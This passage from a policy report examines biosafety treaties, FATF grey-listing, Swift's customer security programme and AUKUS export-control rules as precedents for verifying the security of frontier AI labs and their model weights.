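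These objections conflict, because more intrusive visits would have been better at catching cheats but would also have exposed more secrets. AI inspections would involve the same trade-off, since an inspector who examines a lab closely enough to find its weak points may also learn how it trains its models. The leading state has the most secrets to lose, which may be why the United States was the one to reject the protocol.

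Verification is back under discussion. A working group has spent four years on ways to strengthen the Convention and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported after the August session that only five negotiating days remained. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, but were still far apart on controls over transfers of biological materials and technology. In December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the Convention has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

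Members are supposed to file annual declarations about their facilities and activities in place of inspections. King's College London found that, of the 27 countries that had or planned a BSL-4 laboratory, nine published their declarations, 16 filed them privately and two did not file. The declarations cover BSL-4 laboratories but not BSL-3+ laboratories.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, comes closer to a duty to guard pathogens. It obliges every state to keep non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must take "appropriate effective" measures to account for related materials, secure and physically protect them, and control their export, but the resolution does not specify what those measures are. A committee collects national reports but cannot carry out inspections.

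In the King's College London survey, 20 of the 25 countries with data had at least two-thirds of the required laws and controls in place, but only eight had submitted both a report and an action plan.

Resolution 1540 also avoided the slow ratification that delayed the nuclear Amendment, because the Security Council can bind all states at once. A similar resolution on AI models could pass only if China and Russia did not veto it, and its wording would probably be just as loose.

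### Guidance and voluntary evaluations

Most of the technical detail comes from WHO, which published its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* in 1983 and has revised it three times, most recently in 2020. Countries do not have to follow it. The latest edition relies less on fixed precautions for each biosafety level and more on the laboratory's own assessment of its risks. This spares small clinics from buying equipment they do not need, but it makes laboratories harder to compare, because an outsider can more easily check whether a safety feature is present than whether the decision to omit it was sound.

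Laboratories can also follow ISO 35001, a 2019 international standard for managing biological risk. It covers inventories, insider threats and cybersecurity as well as accidents, so it addresses security more than the biosafety levels do. Garbuglia and colleagues report that its use is still limited and that many countries do not require it for a laboratory licence. They also found that there is no international certification scheme for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Canada, Australia and Singapore, for example, each have their own.

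On May 31, 2024, the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states meet, endorsed a resolution on laboratory biological risks, including both deliberate and accidental releases. It calls on governments to include these risks in their national plans and to train staff, and on WHO's secretariat to give technical help and convene discussions on standards. Governments that ignore the resolution face no penalty.

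WHO also organises Joint External Evaluations, in which foreign experts visit a country that has volunteered and score its readiness for health emergencies, including its biosafety and biosecurity, from 1 to 5. Unlike the reports of the IAEA's advisory missions on nuclear security, the scores are generally public, so a government can compare itself with its neighbours. But the experts assess the national system and do not certify individual laboratories. An early NTI fact sheet on the evaluations found that no international database tracked promises of help with biosafety and biosecurity. Without one, it is hard to know whether a poor score led anyone to fix the problem.

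WHO's newest tool does not involve visits by foreign evaluators. Governments and institutions use it to evaluate their own oversight, and it generates risk scores and a list of suggested actions, according to *Syria's Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026) in the Pandora Report, a biodefence newsletter.

### Safety laws are stronger than security laws

King's College London scored the 27 countries on their laws and regulations. Besides biosafety and biosecurity, it scored oversight of dual-use research, meaning peaceful research that others could misuse to do harm. A selection shows the range:

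| Country | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use research (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 |
| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 17 | 5 |
| France | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Germany | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| Kazakhstan | 16 | 13 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 27 countries, 21 scored high on biosafety, 12 on biosecurity and only Canada on dual-use research. The biosecurity rules that countries lacked are often ones an AI lab would need too. Seventeen countries required physical security, 14 required checks on staff reliability, and 11 had rules on information security and cybersecurity.

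These scores measure laws, not whether laboratories obey them. They also exclude voluntary guidelines and anything a laboratory does beyond what the law requires. A Swiss laboratory may well be much more secure than the country's score of 6 suggests, but Swiss law gives a foreign government little basis for trusting Swiss laboratories in general.

Countries that belonged to international groups did not always have strong laws either. Switzerland scored 13 out of 14 for international engagement. Taiwan, which many of the relevant bodies exclude, scored four but had stronger biosecurity rules than Germany or Switzerland. Kazakhstan also scored higher than both. The United States has worked with Kazakhstan since 2010 on a laboratory for dangerous pathogens. American money and advice may have helped, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that.

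### How American money reaches foreign laboratories

The United States regulates its own laboratories partly through a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it considers most dangerous. An American laboratory must register with the government to hold one, accept inspections and have its staff screened by the FBI. These rules do not legally bind laboratories abroad, but American funders can make similar safeguards a condition of a grant. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a major American funder, has required foreign institutions that use its money for work on select agents to show that they have equivalent safeguards. A foreign laboratory can keep following its own country's rules if a committee of American officials judges the safeguards comparable.

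Since 2025 the US government has tightened its funding conditions considerably, mainly out of concern about gain-of-function research. Such research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful or transmissible, often to learn how it might evolve. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order stopped the US government from paying for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other "countries of concern", as well as in countries whose oversight it considered too weak.

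The permanent rules followed on July 20, 2026, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It stops federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research everywhere, including at home. For other life sciences research abroad, the outcome depends on who does it and where:

- **Countries of concern.** No federal money may go to life sciences research there, however harmless the project. The same applies to institutions and individuals of concern elsewhere outside the United States.
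- **Other countries.** The funding agency must ensure that the institution meets American standards for biosafety and biosecurity oversight. If the research could pose a threat and the country's own oversight is inadequate, the agency must first assess the risk and whether the institution can make up for it.

A well-run laboratory in a poorly regulated country can therefore still qualify. AI developers would probably welcome a similar rule, because they could raise the standard of one data centre without waiting for the host country to pass a law. The rule would not protect the data centre from the host government.

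The checks rely mostly on paperwork. Scientists must state in writing whether their project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could become so, and their institution must certify the application. A new federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Agencies choose their own "risk-based method" for judging oversight at foreign laboratories, and the policy does not require anyone to visit them.

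An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its current funding and be barred from US federal life sciences money for up to five years. One scientist's violation may count against the whole institution. Institutions that take this money must also report risky gain-of-function work that others pay for, so a single grant lets the US government learn about research it does not fund.

The policy gave officials until November 17, 2026, to list the entities of concern and issue guidance, and institutions until January 16, 2027, to set up review bodies. Scientists disagree about the likely effect. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the policy was a step towards getting other countries to meet high American standards. But Segal would rather invest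 in safe facilities and training than prohibit research that helps detect and treat disease, and ASM warned that the policy's broad definitions could weaken the response to future outbreaks.

Funding conditions only influence laboratories that want the money, and they stop working once the funder cuts a country off completely. A Chinese laboratory that can no longer get an American grant has no financial reason to meet American standards, and American officials lose a source of information about it. Cutting off funding may still be the right choice if the research is too dangerous to support on any terms.

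*Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that many experiments with BSL-3 pathogens fall outside both of the main US federal oversight programmes, so some laboratories are not registered with the government.

### Have norms and training been enough?

The four biosafety levels arguably improved laboratory practice without international inspection. They began as an American way of ranking risk and spread to other countries through manuals and professional habit. Most of the countries in the King's College London survey have since turned the basic ideas into law, with 22 of 27 requiring physical or engineering controls. China issued national regulations in November 2004, months after SARS infections at one of its laboratories, and it scored 18 out of 20 for biosafety in the survey. This suggests that a bad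 accident can persuade a government to regulate without any inspector, though only after the accident has done harm.

Training also addresses the most common cause of accidents. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, 69% of which involved procedural errors by staff.

The infection figures seem to point the same way, but they are weak evidence. A 1949 survey of about 5,000 laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found only 712 human cases worldwide in reports from 2000 to 2024. The 1949 figures came from questionnaires sent to laboratories, however, while the later count includes only cases that someone chose to report. Without mandatory reporting, nobody can tell how much of the fall is real.

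The case that large gaps remain is stronger, at least for poorer countries. Of the 34 African countries with a BSL-3 laboratory, 32 lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training, according to the review by Garbuglia and colleagues. KeAi's *Adherence to biosafety and biosecurity protocols* describes a survey of laboratories in Benin that attributed poor biosafety to outdated buildings, too little training, incomplete regulations and a chronic lack of money. WHO guidance can help with training, but it does not fund building improvements such as new ventilation. The training is also still small in scale. WHO's online course on dual-use research had enrolled just over 1,000 people by September 2026 and given certificates to 237.

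Rich countries with high scores have had serious lapses too. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) failed to inactivate anthrax bacteria properly. It also sent another laboratory a mild flu strain contaminated with deadly H5N1, and only the recipient noticed the contamination. The same year, staff found vials dating from 1946 to 1964, some containing smallpox virus, in an unsecured storage room on a federal research campus near Washington. If someone had taken a vial, probably no one would have known. Forgotten copies of a model on an old server would pose a similar risk.

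American laboratories already had domestic inspections when these lapses occurred, so an international inspectorate would not have fully solved the problem. It might still do more for biosecurity than for biosafety. People who work with a dangerous virus have a strong personal reason to avoid accidents, because they are likely to be the first to fall ill. They have much less reason to worry about theft, whose victims may be far away. This may help explain why biosafety laws are much more common than biosecurity laws. AI lab security is almost entirely about preventing theft and tampering, so norms and training would probably achieve less there than they have for biosafety.

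Specialists have asked for outside checks more than once. In 2023 King's College London recommended peer reviews between laboratories and an international mechanism to audit compliance with ISO 35001. In September 2026 Garbuglia and colleagues were still proposing an independent international auditing body. Auditing all 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories every year would take about ten visits a day. Auditing the 110 BSL-4 laboratories would take about two a week, and there are even fewer leading AI developers.

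## Banks and payments: peer evaluation, public listing and network rules

Unlike nuclear material and pathogens, banking has a system in which foreign experts assess nearly every country's rules, and a country that does badly can be put on a public list, which reduces the foreign money it receives. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris that is not based on a treaty, runs this system to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. A second system covers individual firms. Swift, the company whose network carries payment messages between banks, sets security rules that all its users must follow.

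Criminals can launder money through whichever country checks least, just as thieves can steal model weights from whichever site is least secure. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes global safeguards as no stronger than those of the weakest jurisdiction.

### A standard without a treaty

The G7 governments founded the FATF in 1989. Its standard is a set of 40 Recommendations for governments, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Countries take part by joining the FATF or one of nine regional bodies modelled on it. The whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026).

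Each country receives two sets of scores (Kida and Paetzold 2021, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, appendix). One set rates the country's laws against each Recommendation, from non-compliant to compliant. The other rates results on 11 "immediate outcomes", from low to high. A country that outlaws money laundering but never prosecutes anyone for it could do well on the first set and badly on the second. The FATF looked mainly at laws in the early 2000s and shifted its attention to results when it revised its method in 2012–13.

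A standard for AI labs would need both kinds of score, because a government could copy RAND's SL4 controls into law within months and still have no inspector able to tell whether a data centre meets them.

### Evaluation by other governments

The FATF relies on peer evaluation by experts from other member countries and has no large inspectorate. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), sets out the timetable. The FATF's secretariat fixes the dates at least six months before a visit, and the country must then supply evidence that it meets the standard. A team of about five people, including at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement specialist, spends around ten working days there. Over at least the next 27 weeks, the team drafts its report, the country comments on it and outside reviewers check it. The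 members then debate the report at a plenary meeting, where they decide its final wording and ratings.

Peer evaluation costs less than a permanent staff of inspectors, and governments may find criticism easier to accept from countries that will face the same examination. But the country under review can argue for better ratings at the plenary, where the other delegates know that their own countries will also be reviewed.

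Governments cannot easily avoid an evaluation. A country that refuses to join a regional body, or to let its report be published on time, can face a review for that reason alone. By contrast, the IAEA sends advisory missions on nuclear security only when a country invites them.

### From poor scores to the grey list

In the round of evaluations before the present one, any of these results was enough to start a closer review:

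| Scores | Results that triggered a review |
|---|---|
| Laws (40 Recommendations) | 20 or more rated non-compliant or only partially compliant, or 3 or more of six core Recommendations rated that low |
| Results (11 outcomes) | 9 or more rated low or moderate, with at least two of them low, or 6 or more rated low |

A member can also nominate a country because of a specific threat, but Kida and Paetzold note that this is rare and needs the agreement of the whole membership.

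What happens next takes years:

1. **Observation.** The country has one year to fix its problems before the FATF considers naming it in public.
2. **Action plan.** If progress is too slow, the FATF and the country draw up a plan with deadlines, and the country's leaders must commit to it.
3. **Grey list.** The FATF names the country as a "jurisdiction under increased monitoring" and reports on its progress every February, June and October.
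4. **Removal.** Once the country has completed all or nearly all of the plan, a team visits to confirm that the reforms are under way and likely to last. The next plenary then decides.

The black list is for countries with more serious failings, including those that will not commit to a plan. The FATF calls on all governments to have banks apply extra checks to business with these countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. As of October 30, 2026, the countries on the list were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and the FATF called for countermeasures against the first two, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

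FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) included 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June. In October, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. It kept Vietnam on the list and put the country on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

The FATF can keep a country on its list even after it has nearly completed its action plan. According to the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2022), Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its 2018 plan but stayed on the list. It still had to show that it was investigating and prosecuting senior leaders of terrorist groups. Syria and Yemen had finished their plans on paper by June 2014, but no team could safely visit to check, and both were still listed twelve years later. A similar rule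 for AI would deny approval to any data centre that inspectors could not enter, whatever the reason.

The grey list works through banks, although it doesn't order anyone to act, because bank supervisors can punish banks for handling criminal money. The US Treasury tells American banks to consider the FATF's lists when setting their policies, and the Basel Institute on Governance (2025) points out that the EU and the UK draw on them for their own lists. Lagarda and Verastegui add that many banks build formal country ratings into their compliance software, so a new listing can automatically tighten checks on payments. A bank that does little business in the country may find it cheaper to leave than to do the checks, a response known as de-risking.

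### What grey-listing does to capital flows

The best-known estimate comes from a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Kida and Paetzold. They found that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF grey-lists a country. Inflows here means all the money that foreigners put into the country, including money for new factories, shares, bonds and bank loans.

The difficulty in measuring this is that countries with weak financial rules often have other problems that scare off investors. In simplified form, the paper estimates this equation for each country and quarter:

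capital inflow (% of GDP) = α × grey-listed + effects of other factors + fixed country effect + error

"Grey-listed" equals 1 from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it, and 0 otherwise. The country fixed effect controls for country characteristics that don't change during the period. The main estimate, α, is the change in inflows associated with listing.

The other factors could range from American interest rates to the country's credit rating. With variations and combinations, there were 2,842 candidates, far too many for an ordinary regression. The paper therefore uses lasso, a machine learning method that penalizes each variable's weight and so drops those that contribute little. The first run picks the variables that best predict capital inflows, and the second picks those that best predict grey-listing. An ordinary regression then includes both sets. The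 second run matters because leaving out a variable that helps predict listing, such as a falling credit rating, could make the listing appear to cause an outflow that would have happened anyway.

The estimated α was −7.6, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.5 to −4.6. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%.

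There are several reasons not to lean too heavily on the 7.6% figure:

- The data covered up to 81 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, but only 28 had been on the list, and only about 0.7% of the observations came from grey-listing periods.
- The estimate depends on the window. It shrinks to 4.8% with one quarter on either side of the announcement and grows to 8.2% with four.
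- Lasso can only choose among variables that someone has measured. A corruption scandal that led to both a listing and an exodus of investors would still distort the result.
- The drop did not last. In a simpler analysis of the same period, inflows recovered within a few quarters, and residents also sent less money abroad around the time of listing, which offset part of the loss.

Earlier estimates of the effect of listing ranged from almost none to large. Using data on 86 countries up to 2024, Lagarda and Verastegui estimated that listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their estimate may differ from earlier ones partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from changes that banks had already made during the evaluation. They also found that countries regained only 40–70% of the loss after removal from the list, probably because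 banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

For a hypothetical economy with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the IMF paper's figure would mean $1.9 billion less foreign capital per quarter around the time of listing. The newer range would mean $325 million to $650 million less, and even the low end would be large enough to concern a finance minister.

### The United Arab Emirates, 2020 to 2024

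The FATF adopted its evaluation of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in February 2020. Over the next two years the UAE fully or largely addressed more than half of the main recommendations, but the FATF still put it on the grey list on March 4, 2022.

The UAE's action plan had seven points, and most of them required the country to show results, not just pass another law. It had to show a sustained rise in effective money laundering investigations and prosecutions. It also had to make more requests to other countries for legal help, get more and better reports of suspicious transactions from its banks, and actively look for people evading sanctions.

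The reforms that the FATF recognised in the UAE included a special court for financial crime and an executive office to coordinate the work, according to Investment International. Hogan Lovells' *UAE removed from the FATF's grey list* says that the FATF acknowledged "significant progress" in October 2023. The FATF removed the UAE from the list on February 23, 2024. Bloomberg's *UAE Removed From Watchdog's Dirty Money List in Fast Turnaround* (2024) noted that the removal had taken less than two years.

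The UAE does not seem to have suffered the loss of investment that the IMF paper's findings suggest. Foreign direct investment rose by 10% in 2022, to $22.7 billion, according to The National's *The merit in UAE's removal from the financial grey list* (2024), which credits the country's position as a financial hub. High oil prices that year probably helped too. One country's experience does not refute an average effect, and the UAE was not in the IMF paper's sample. But the case makes it harder to explain why the government moved so quickly. It may have been concerned about smaller problems, such as slower transfers and higher fees between banks, or about its reputation, which matters a great deal to a country that sells financial services.

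Some doubted the result. Transparency International's *Unfinished business* recounts that after the removal, the European Commission proposed taking the UAE off the EU's own list as well, but the European Parliament blocked the move. The Parliament let it through a year later. Transparency International EU objected in *Transparency International deplores EU Parliament failure to oppose United Arab Emirates delisting* that known fugitives and politically connected foreigners still held property in the UAE without proper checks. It expected the FATF to reassess the country in 2026.

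The process took four years, from the adoption of the evaluation to removal. That is tolerable for banking law, but an AI model that was at the frontier when inspectors criticised a data centre would be long out of date by the time the country answered them.

### Box-ticking, poor countries and powerful friends

The FATF's record looks good at first. By October 2024 it had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly named 112, of which 85 (76%) had made the necessary reforms and come off the lists, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. Governments do not usually reform their financial laws this readily at the request of other countries.

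Critics reply that many of these reforms are for show. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whose 2025 work Lagarda and Verastegui cite, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while harming their economies. There is some support for this in the lists, since 12 of the 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam, had been removed from it before. But the FATF also made its test harder in the meantime, so a country that passed on its laws in 2014 could fail on its results ten years later without getting worse.

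There is also little evidence on whether the system reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their findings concern financial flows and do not show whether listing reduces money laundering. An AI regime could similarly track how many governments adopted a security standard without measuring whether model theft declined.

In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria for the new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, to reduce the burden on poor countries. A country that scores badly now gets priority for review if it is an FATF member, has a high income or has a financial sector worth more than $10 billion, twice the previous threshold. The least developed countries are exempt unless the members agree that they pose a significant risk. Those that are reviewed may get two years of observation instead of one. The FATF (2024) expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity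 countries on the list in the coming round. Every country evaluated in the new round also gets a dated list of its most important reforms to complete within three years.

This approach would suit AI quite well because few poor countries will host frontier models soon, and evaluating all 200 jurisdictions would waste the time of experts who are badly needed elsewhere.

The complaint about lenience towards powerful countries is harder to judge. Russia was on an early version of the list from 2000 to 2002 but has not been on the current one. The FATF has suspended Russia's membership, but Transparency International EU considers the country's absence from the list a notable gap. No G7 country appears among the names Kida and Paetzold compiled for 2000 to 2017, or on the June 2026 list. This may be because rich countries have better laws and more investigators, but they also founded the FATF and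 sit in the plenary that decides who is listed.

Membership has not always kept countries off the list, since Argentina, Greece and Turkey were all listed while they were members. The new criteria also prioritize members for review. Reports on Italy and Canada, both in the G7, were among the first the plenary adopted in the new round, so there will soon be better evidence of how the FATF treats its founders. The FATF has also tried to give non-members more say. Jamaica and Nigeria attended the June 2026 plenary as guests in their own right, and a new strategy group includes the heads of the regional bodies.

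The United States would face the same suspicion if it led an evaluation scheme for AI labs. Without a binding standard for its own labs, it might score poorly in an honest first round.

### Swift's rules for its own users

The FATF evaluates countries, while Swift's programme applies to individual institutions. A theft in 2016 prompted the programme. Attackers obtained the Swift credentials of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and used them to send payment instructions in its name, stealing about $81 million, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. Messages sent with the bank's own credentials looked genuine, so the attackers did not need to break into Swift's central systems. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over the theft.

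Swift connects more than 11,500 institutions, by the count in Finastra's *Swift CSP attestation*, and any of them could have been the next way in. The company responded with the Customer Security Programme, which sets the same framework of controls for users everywhere. The 2024 version had 25 mandatory controls and 7 advisory ones, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2024*, though which of them apply depends on how a user connects. They serve three objectives:

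- **Secure the environment.** A bank must, for instance, separate its Swift systems from the rest of its computers.
- **Know and limit access.** Staff need more than a password to log in, and each person gets only the access the job requires.
- **Detect and respond.** The bank must look for unusual activity and have a plan for an attack.

These requirements are modest by the standards of AI security. Multifactor authentication, for example, is already an SL1 control on RAND's scale. Swift has to set a minimum that a small bank in a poor country can meet, but a regime for a few dozen frontier data centres could require much more.

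Swift issues a new version of its security controls every July. Each user must attest by the end of December that it complies, and new users must attest before connecting. According to Elevate Consult, an institution that fully complied in 2025 may have gaps in 2026 without having changed anything. The yearly updates are a nuisance for banks, but they keep the rules far more current with attackers' methods than the nuclear guidance is.

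Swift at first accepted users' own statements of compliance. Since 2021 it has also required an independent assessment, according to Hunto AI's *SWIFT CSCF Compliance Checklist*. The term "independent" is used loosely, because suitably qualified people inside the institution may do the assessment, as Protiviti's *SWIFT Security Attestation* explains. An internal auditor is a better assessor than the manager who runs the system, but still works for the bank. For AI labs facing state attackers, an outside assessor would be worth the extra effort.

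Two groups can act on the result. The first is the bank's counterparties, the other institutions it deals with. They can ask to see its attestation, which the bank can share through a Swift application. If the bank refuses or admits to gaps, they may be less willing to accept its payment instructions. Swift reported early on that this exchange was driving compliance, because institutions wanted to prove their security to one another.

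The second group is the supervisors. Deloitte's *Swift CSP compliance* says that Swift reserves the right to report users who submit no attestation, lack a valid one or fail to meet the mandatory controls that apply to them. In the United States, for example, a report might go to the Federal Reserve. Swift cannot fine a bank as a regulator can, so it relies on an authority that the bank already has to obey.

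How well users comply is less clear. Swift's *Helping customers strengthen their cyber defences* describes attestation and compliance rates as "solid" without giving a figure, and the company has an interest in a good result. Deloitte, which sells assessments, reports that even previously compliant organisations often find new gaps. An AI regime should publish the share of sites that pass an outside assessment, which it can do without naming them.

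Swift applies its security programme to banks through the terms for using its network, so it did not need their governments to pass laws. An American AI developer could similarly write security terms into its contract with a foreign data centre without waiting for legislation. But the contract would not bind the host government, and the risk from that government calls for something closer to the FATF's country assessments.

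### What the excluded party loses

Both systems depend on exclusion being harmful. A grey-listed country loses some foreign capital and some of its links to foreign banks. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries that trade more and have fewer restrictions on capital. A blacklisted country can lose much of its remaining access. A bank with a poor attestation risks losing the trust of its counterparties. A prospective user that does not attest cannot send Swift messages, which makes ordinary international banking very difficult.

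The threat of listing does not work on countries with little left to lose. Iran and North Korea were already on the black list in February 2021 and are still there. Sanctions had already cut both off from most Western finance, so the prospect of normal banking after a few reforms was probably never very credible. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that exclusion may also push people in listed countries toward informal transfers or cryptocurrencies, which are harder for supervisors to monitor.

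A country that fails an AI security evaluation could lose the right to host frontier models, the investment that comes with them and perhaps its supply of advanced chips. These losses would hurt a government whose economic plans depend on foreign-built data centres. They would matter much less to China, which develops its own models, or to a country content with open-weight models.

The FATF's lists also work because thousands of banks face penalties at home for ignoring the risks of money laundering. An AI security list would rely on far fewer companies, mainly chipmakers, cloud providers and the developers themselves. It would be easier to enforce, since a government would have only a handful of firms to supervise. But unless the law punishes these firms for supplying a badly secured site, the list would depend on them turning away very large customers voluntarily.

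Publicity is also riskier for AI labs than for banks. The FATF publishes each country's remaining weaknesses three times a year, and money launderers can read them as well as investors. Publishing that much detail about AI labs would be dangerous, as it would be for nuclear sites. A regime could combine the two systems by publishing an overall rating for each country, as the FATF does, and sharing each site's details only with its supervisor and business partners, as Swift does.

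## Defence technology among allies: how AUKUS defined comparable controls

In defence trade, the United States has measured two allies against its own rules, whereas the FATF measures countries against a standard its members agreed on together. A law of December 2023 required the president to decide whether Australia and Britain control arms exports about as well as America does, and to exempt them from most arms-export licences if so. The two countries are America's partners in AUKUS, a 2021 security pact that aims to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to develop other military technology jointly. AUKUS is probably the closest precedent for certifying allies' AI security, though its test dealt mainly with who may receive technology and hardly covered physical or network security.

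### Agreements on secrets and clearances

Before the United States regularly shares military secrets with another government, the two usually sign a general security agreement. The recipient promises to protect the information about as well as the originator does, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass it to a third country without the originator's consent. Only people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work may see it. The agreements also commonly let each side's security experts visit the other to see how it protects the information.

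Each government vets its own people and companies. If an American firm wants to send classified drawings to a British factory, the British government confirms that the factory has a facility clearance (official approval to do secret work) and that the engineers involved have personal clearances. The American side relies on this assurance and does not repeat the vetting.

This is mutual recognition for a particular purpose, and it falls well short of a common clearance. A British engineer cannot use a British clearance to take a job that requires an American one. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, reports that many defence firms operate in all three AUKUS countries, but that their branches often cannot discuss sensitive work with one another because the governments classify information differently. Slow clearances also keep key staff off projects. The centre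 recommends a more transparent and reciprocal vetting process.

Governments also examine a company's owners, which matters for AI developers with foreign investors. A foreign-owned firm can do classified work in the United States under a special security agreement that limits its parent's access. For the most sensitive information, officials also had to determine that the arrangement served the national interest. According to the United States Studies Centre, the British government reported in 2019 that the US government had waived this lengthy step for British companies.

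Like the American rules for defence contractors, these arrangements do not normally cover an AI developer's own weights.

The United States first tried to replace licences for Australia and the United Kingdom with two treaties, signed in 2007, that let an "approved community" of vetted firms trade defence goods for specified government purposes. The treaties took effect only in 2012 and 2013. A 2010 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports*, requires new legislation to change the criteria for joining the community.

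### What Congress required

The State Department controls exports of weapons, their parts and the related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An engineer who emails a controlled design to a foreign colleague has exported it. To exempt the two allies from licences under these rules, the president had to find that each had a comparable system. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* sets out seven elements, each of which has a rough equivalent for AI labs:

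| What the ally must have | Possible equivalent for AI labs |
|---|---|
| Conditions on handling American items, including written American approval before re-export | No transfer of weights to a third country without American consent |
| Binding promises from all end users about use and onward transfer | Security terms in contracts with data centres |
| A watchlist, and cooperation with American law enforcement that covers firms and their employees | Shared information on suspect staff, investors and contractors |
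| A list of controlled items that covers everything the exemption covers | A list of models that need protection |
| Controls on technology sent by phone or electronically | Controls on remote access to weights and on algorithmic insights |
| Controls on giving unclassified defence information to foreign nationals | Rules for foreign staff |
| Penalties for violations | The same |

The ally also had to control military training and exempt the United States from its own export controls in return.

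None of the seven elements sets a level of physical or digital protection. Companies asked the three governments to harmonise their cybersecurity standards, but the US State Department said in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) that this was outside the scope of the rule, and repeated that answer a year later. Firms in each country follow their own government's security rules. An AI agreement modelled on AUKUS would therefore need to add the most important part, a comparison of how well each country's labs resist theft.

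The procedure is a better model. The president had 120 days to decide whether each ally's controls were comparable. If an ally failed, the president had to tell Congress which elements fell short, what the ally needed to do and how the United States was helping. The president then had to reassess the ally at least every 120 days. Once an ally passed, the exemption had to follow immediately. This gave the allies a specific list of problems to fix and American officials a regular deadline, which the nuclear agreements lacked.

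Some supporters of AUKUS had wanted Congress to grant the exemption outright. A Defense News opinion article, *Is the FY24 NDAA a missed opportunity for AUKUS technology sharing* (2023), criticized the law for repeating an old requirement and leaving the outcome to officials with a history of reluctance. The first deadline passed in April 2024 without a positive finding, but on August 15 the administration found the Australian and British systems comparable, as Bloomberg's *US Eases Export Controls for Aukus Alliance With Australia, UK* (2024) reported. This was less than eight months after the law was signed, though both countries are among America's closest allies and had already shared secrets with it for decades.

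### What Australia and Britain changed

Australia passed a new law in March 2024. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia’s Defence Trade Controls Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, says that it brought the country's controls closer to the American ones. The Australian Department of Defence lists three new offences, which apply to people who act without a required permit:

- supplying controlled technology to a non-exempt foreign person inside Australia
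- passing on certain controlled goods or technology that someone had earlier exported from Australia
- providing services related to military goods to foreign nationals outside Australia.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills (2024) considers the first offence perhaps the most significant change. Under it, showing a controlled design to a foreign colleague in Melbourne can require a permit, much as sending it overseas does. The controlled list includes civilian technology with military uses, such as cryptography. The Australian Parliament's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* (2024) gives some weight to allied vetting, because its definition of a "covered security clearance" includes clearances from countries such as Canada and New Zealand.

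The industry association Ai Group (2024) warned that the offences carry strict and absolute liability, so prosecutors do not have to prove intent for every part of them. It also noted that a companion law regulates the work former defence staff may do, and said employers might need to change employment agreements. Universities and the Australian Academy of Science objected that the original bill could criminalise ordinary research with foreign colleagues, and parliament added an exception for fundamental research. A similar exception would help academics who publish their AI research, but not a frontier developer that keeps its methods secret.

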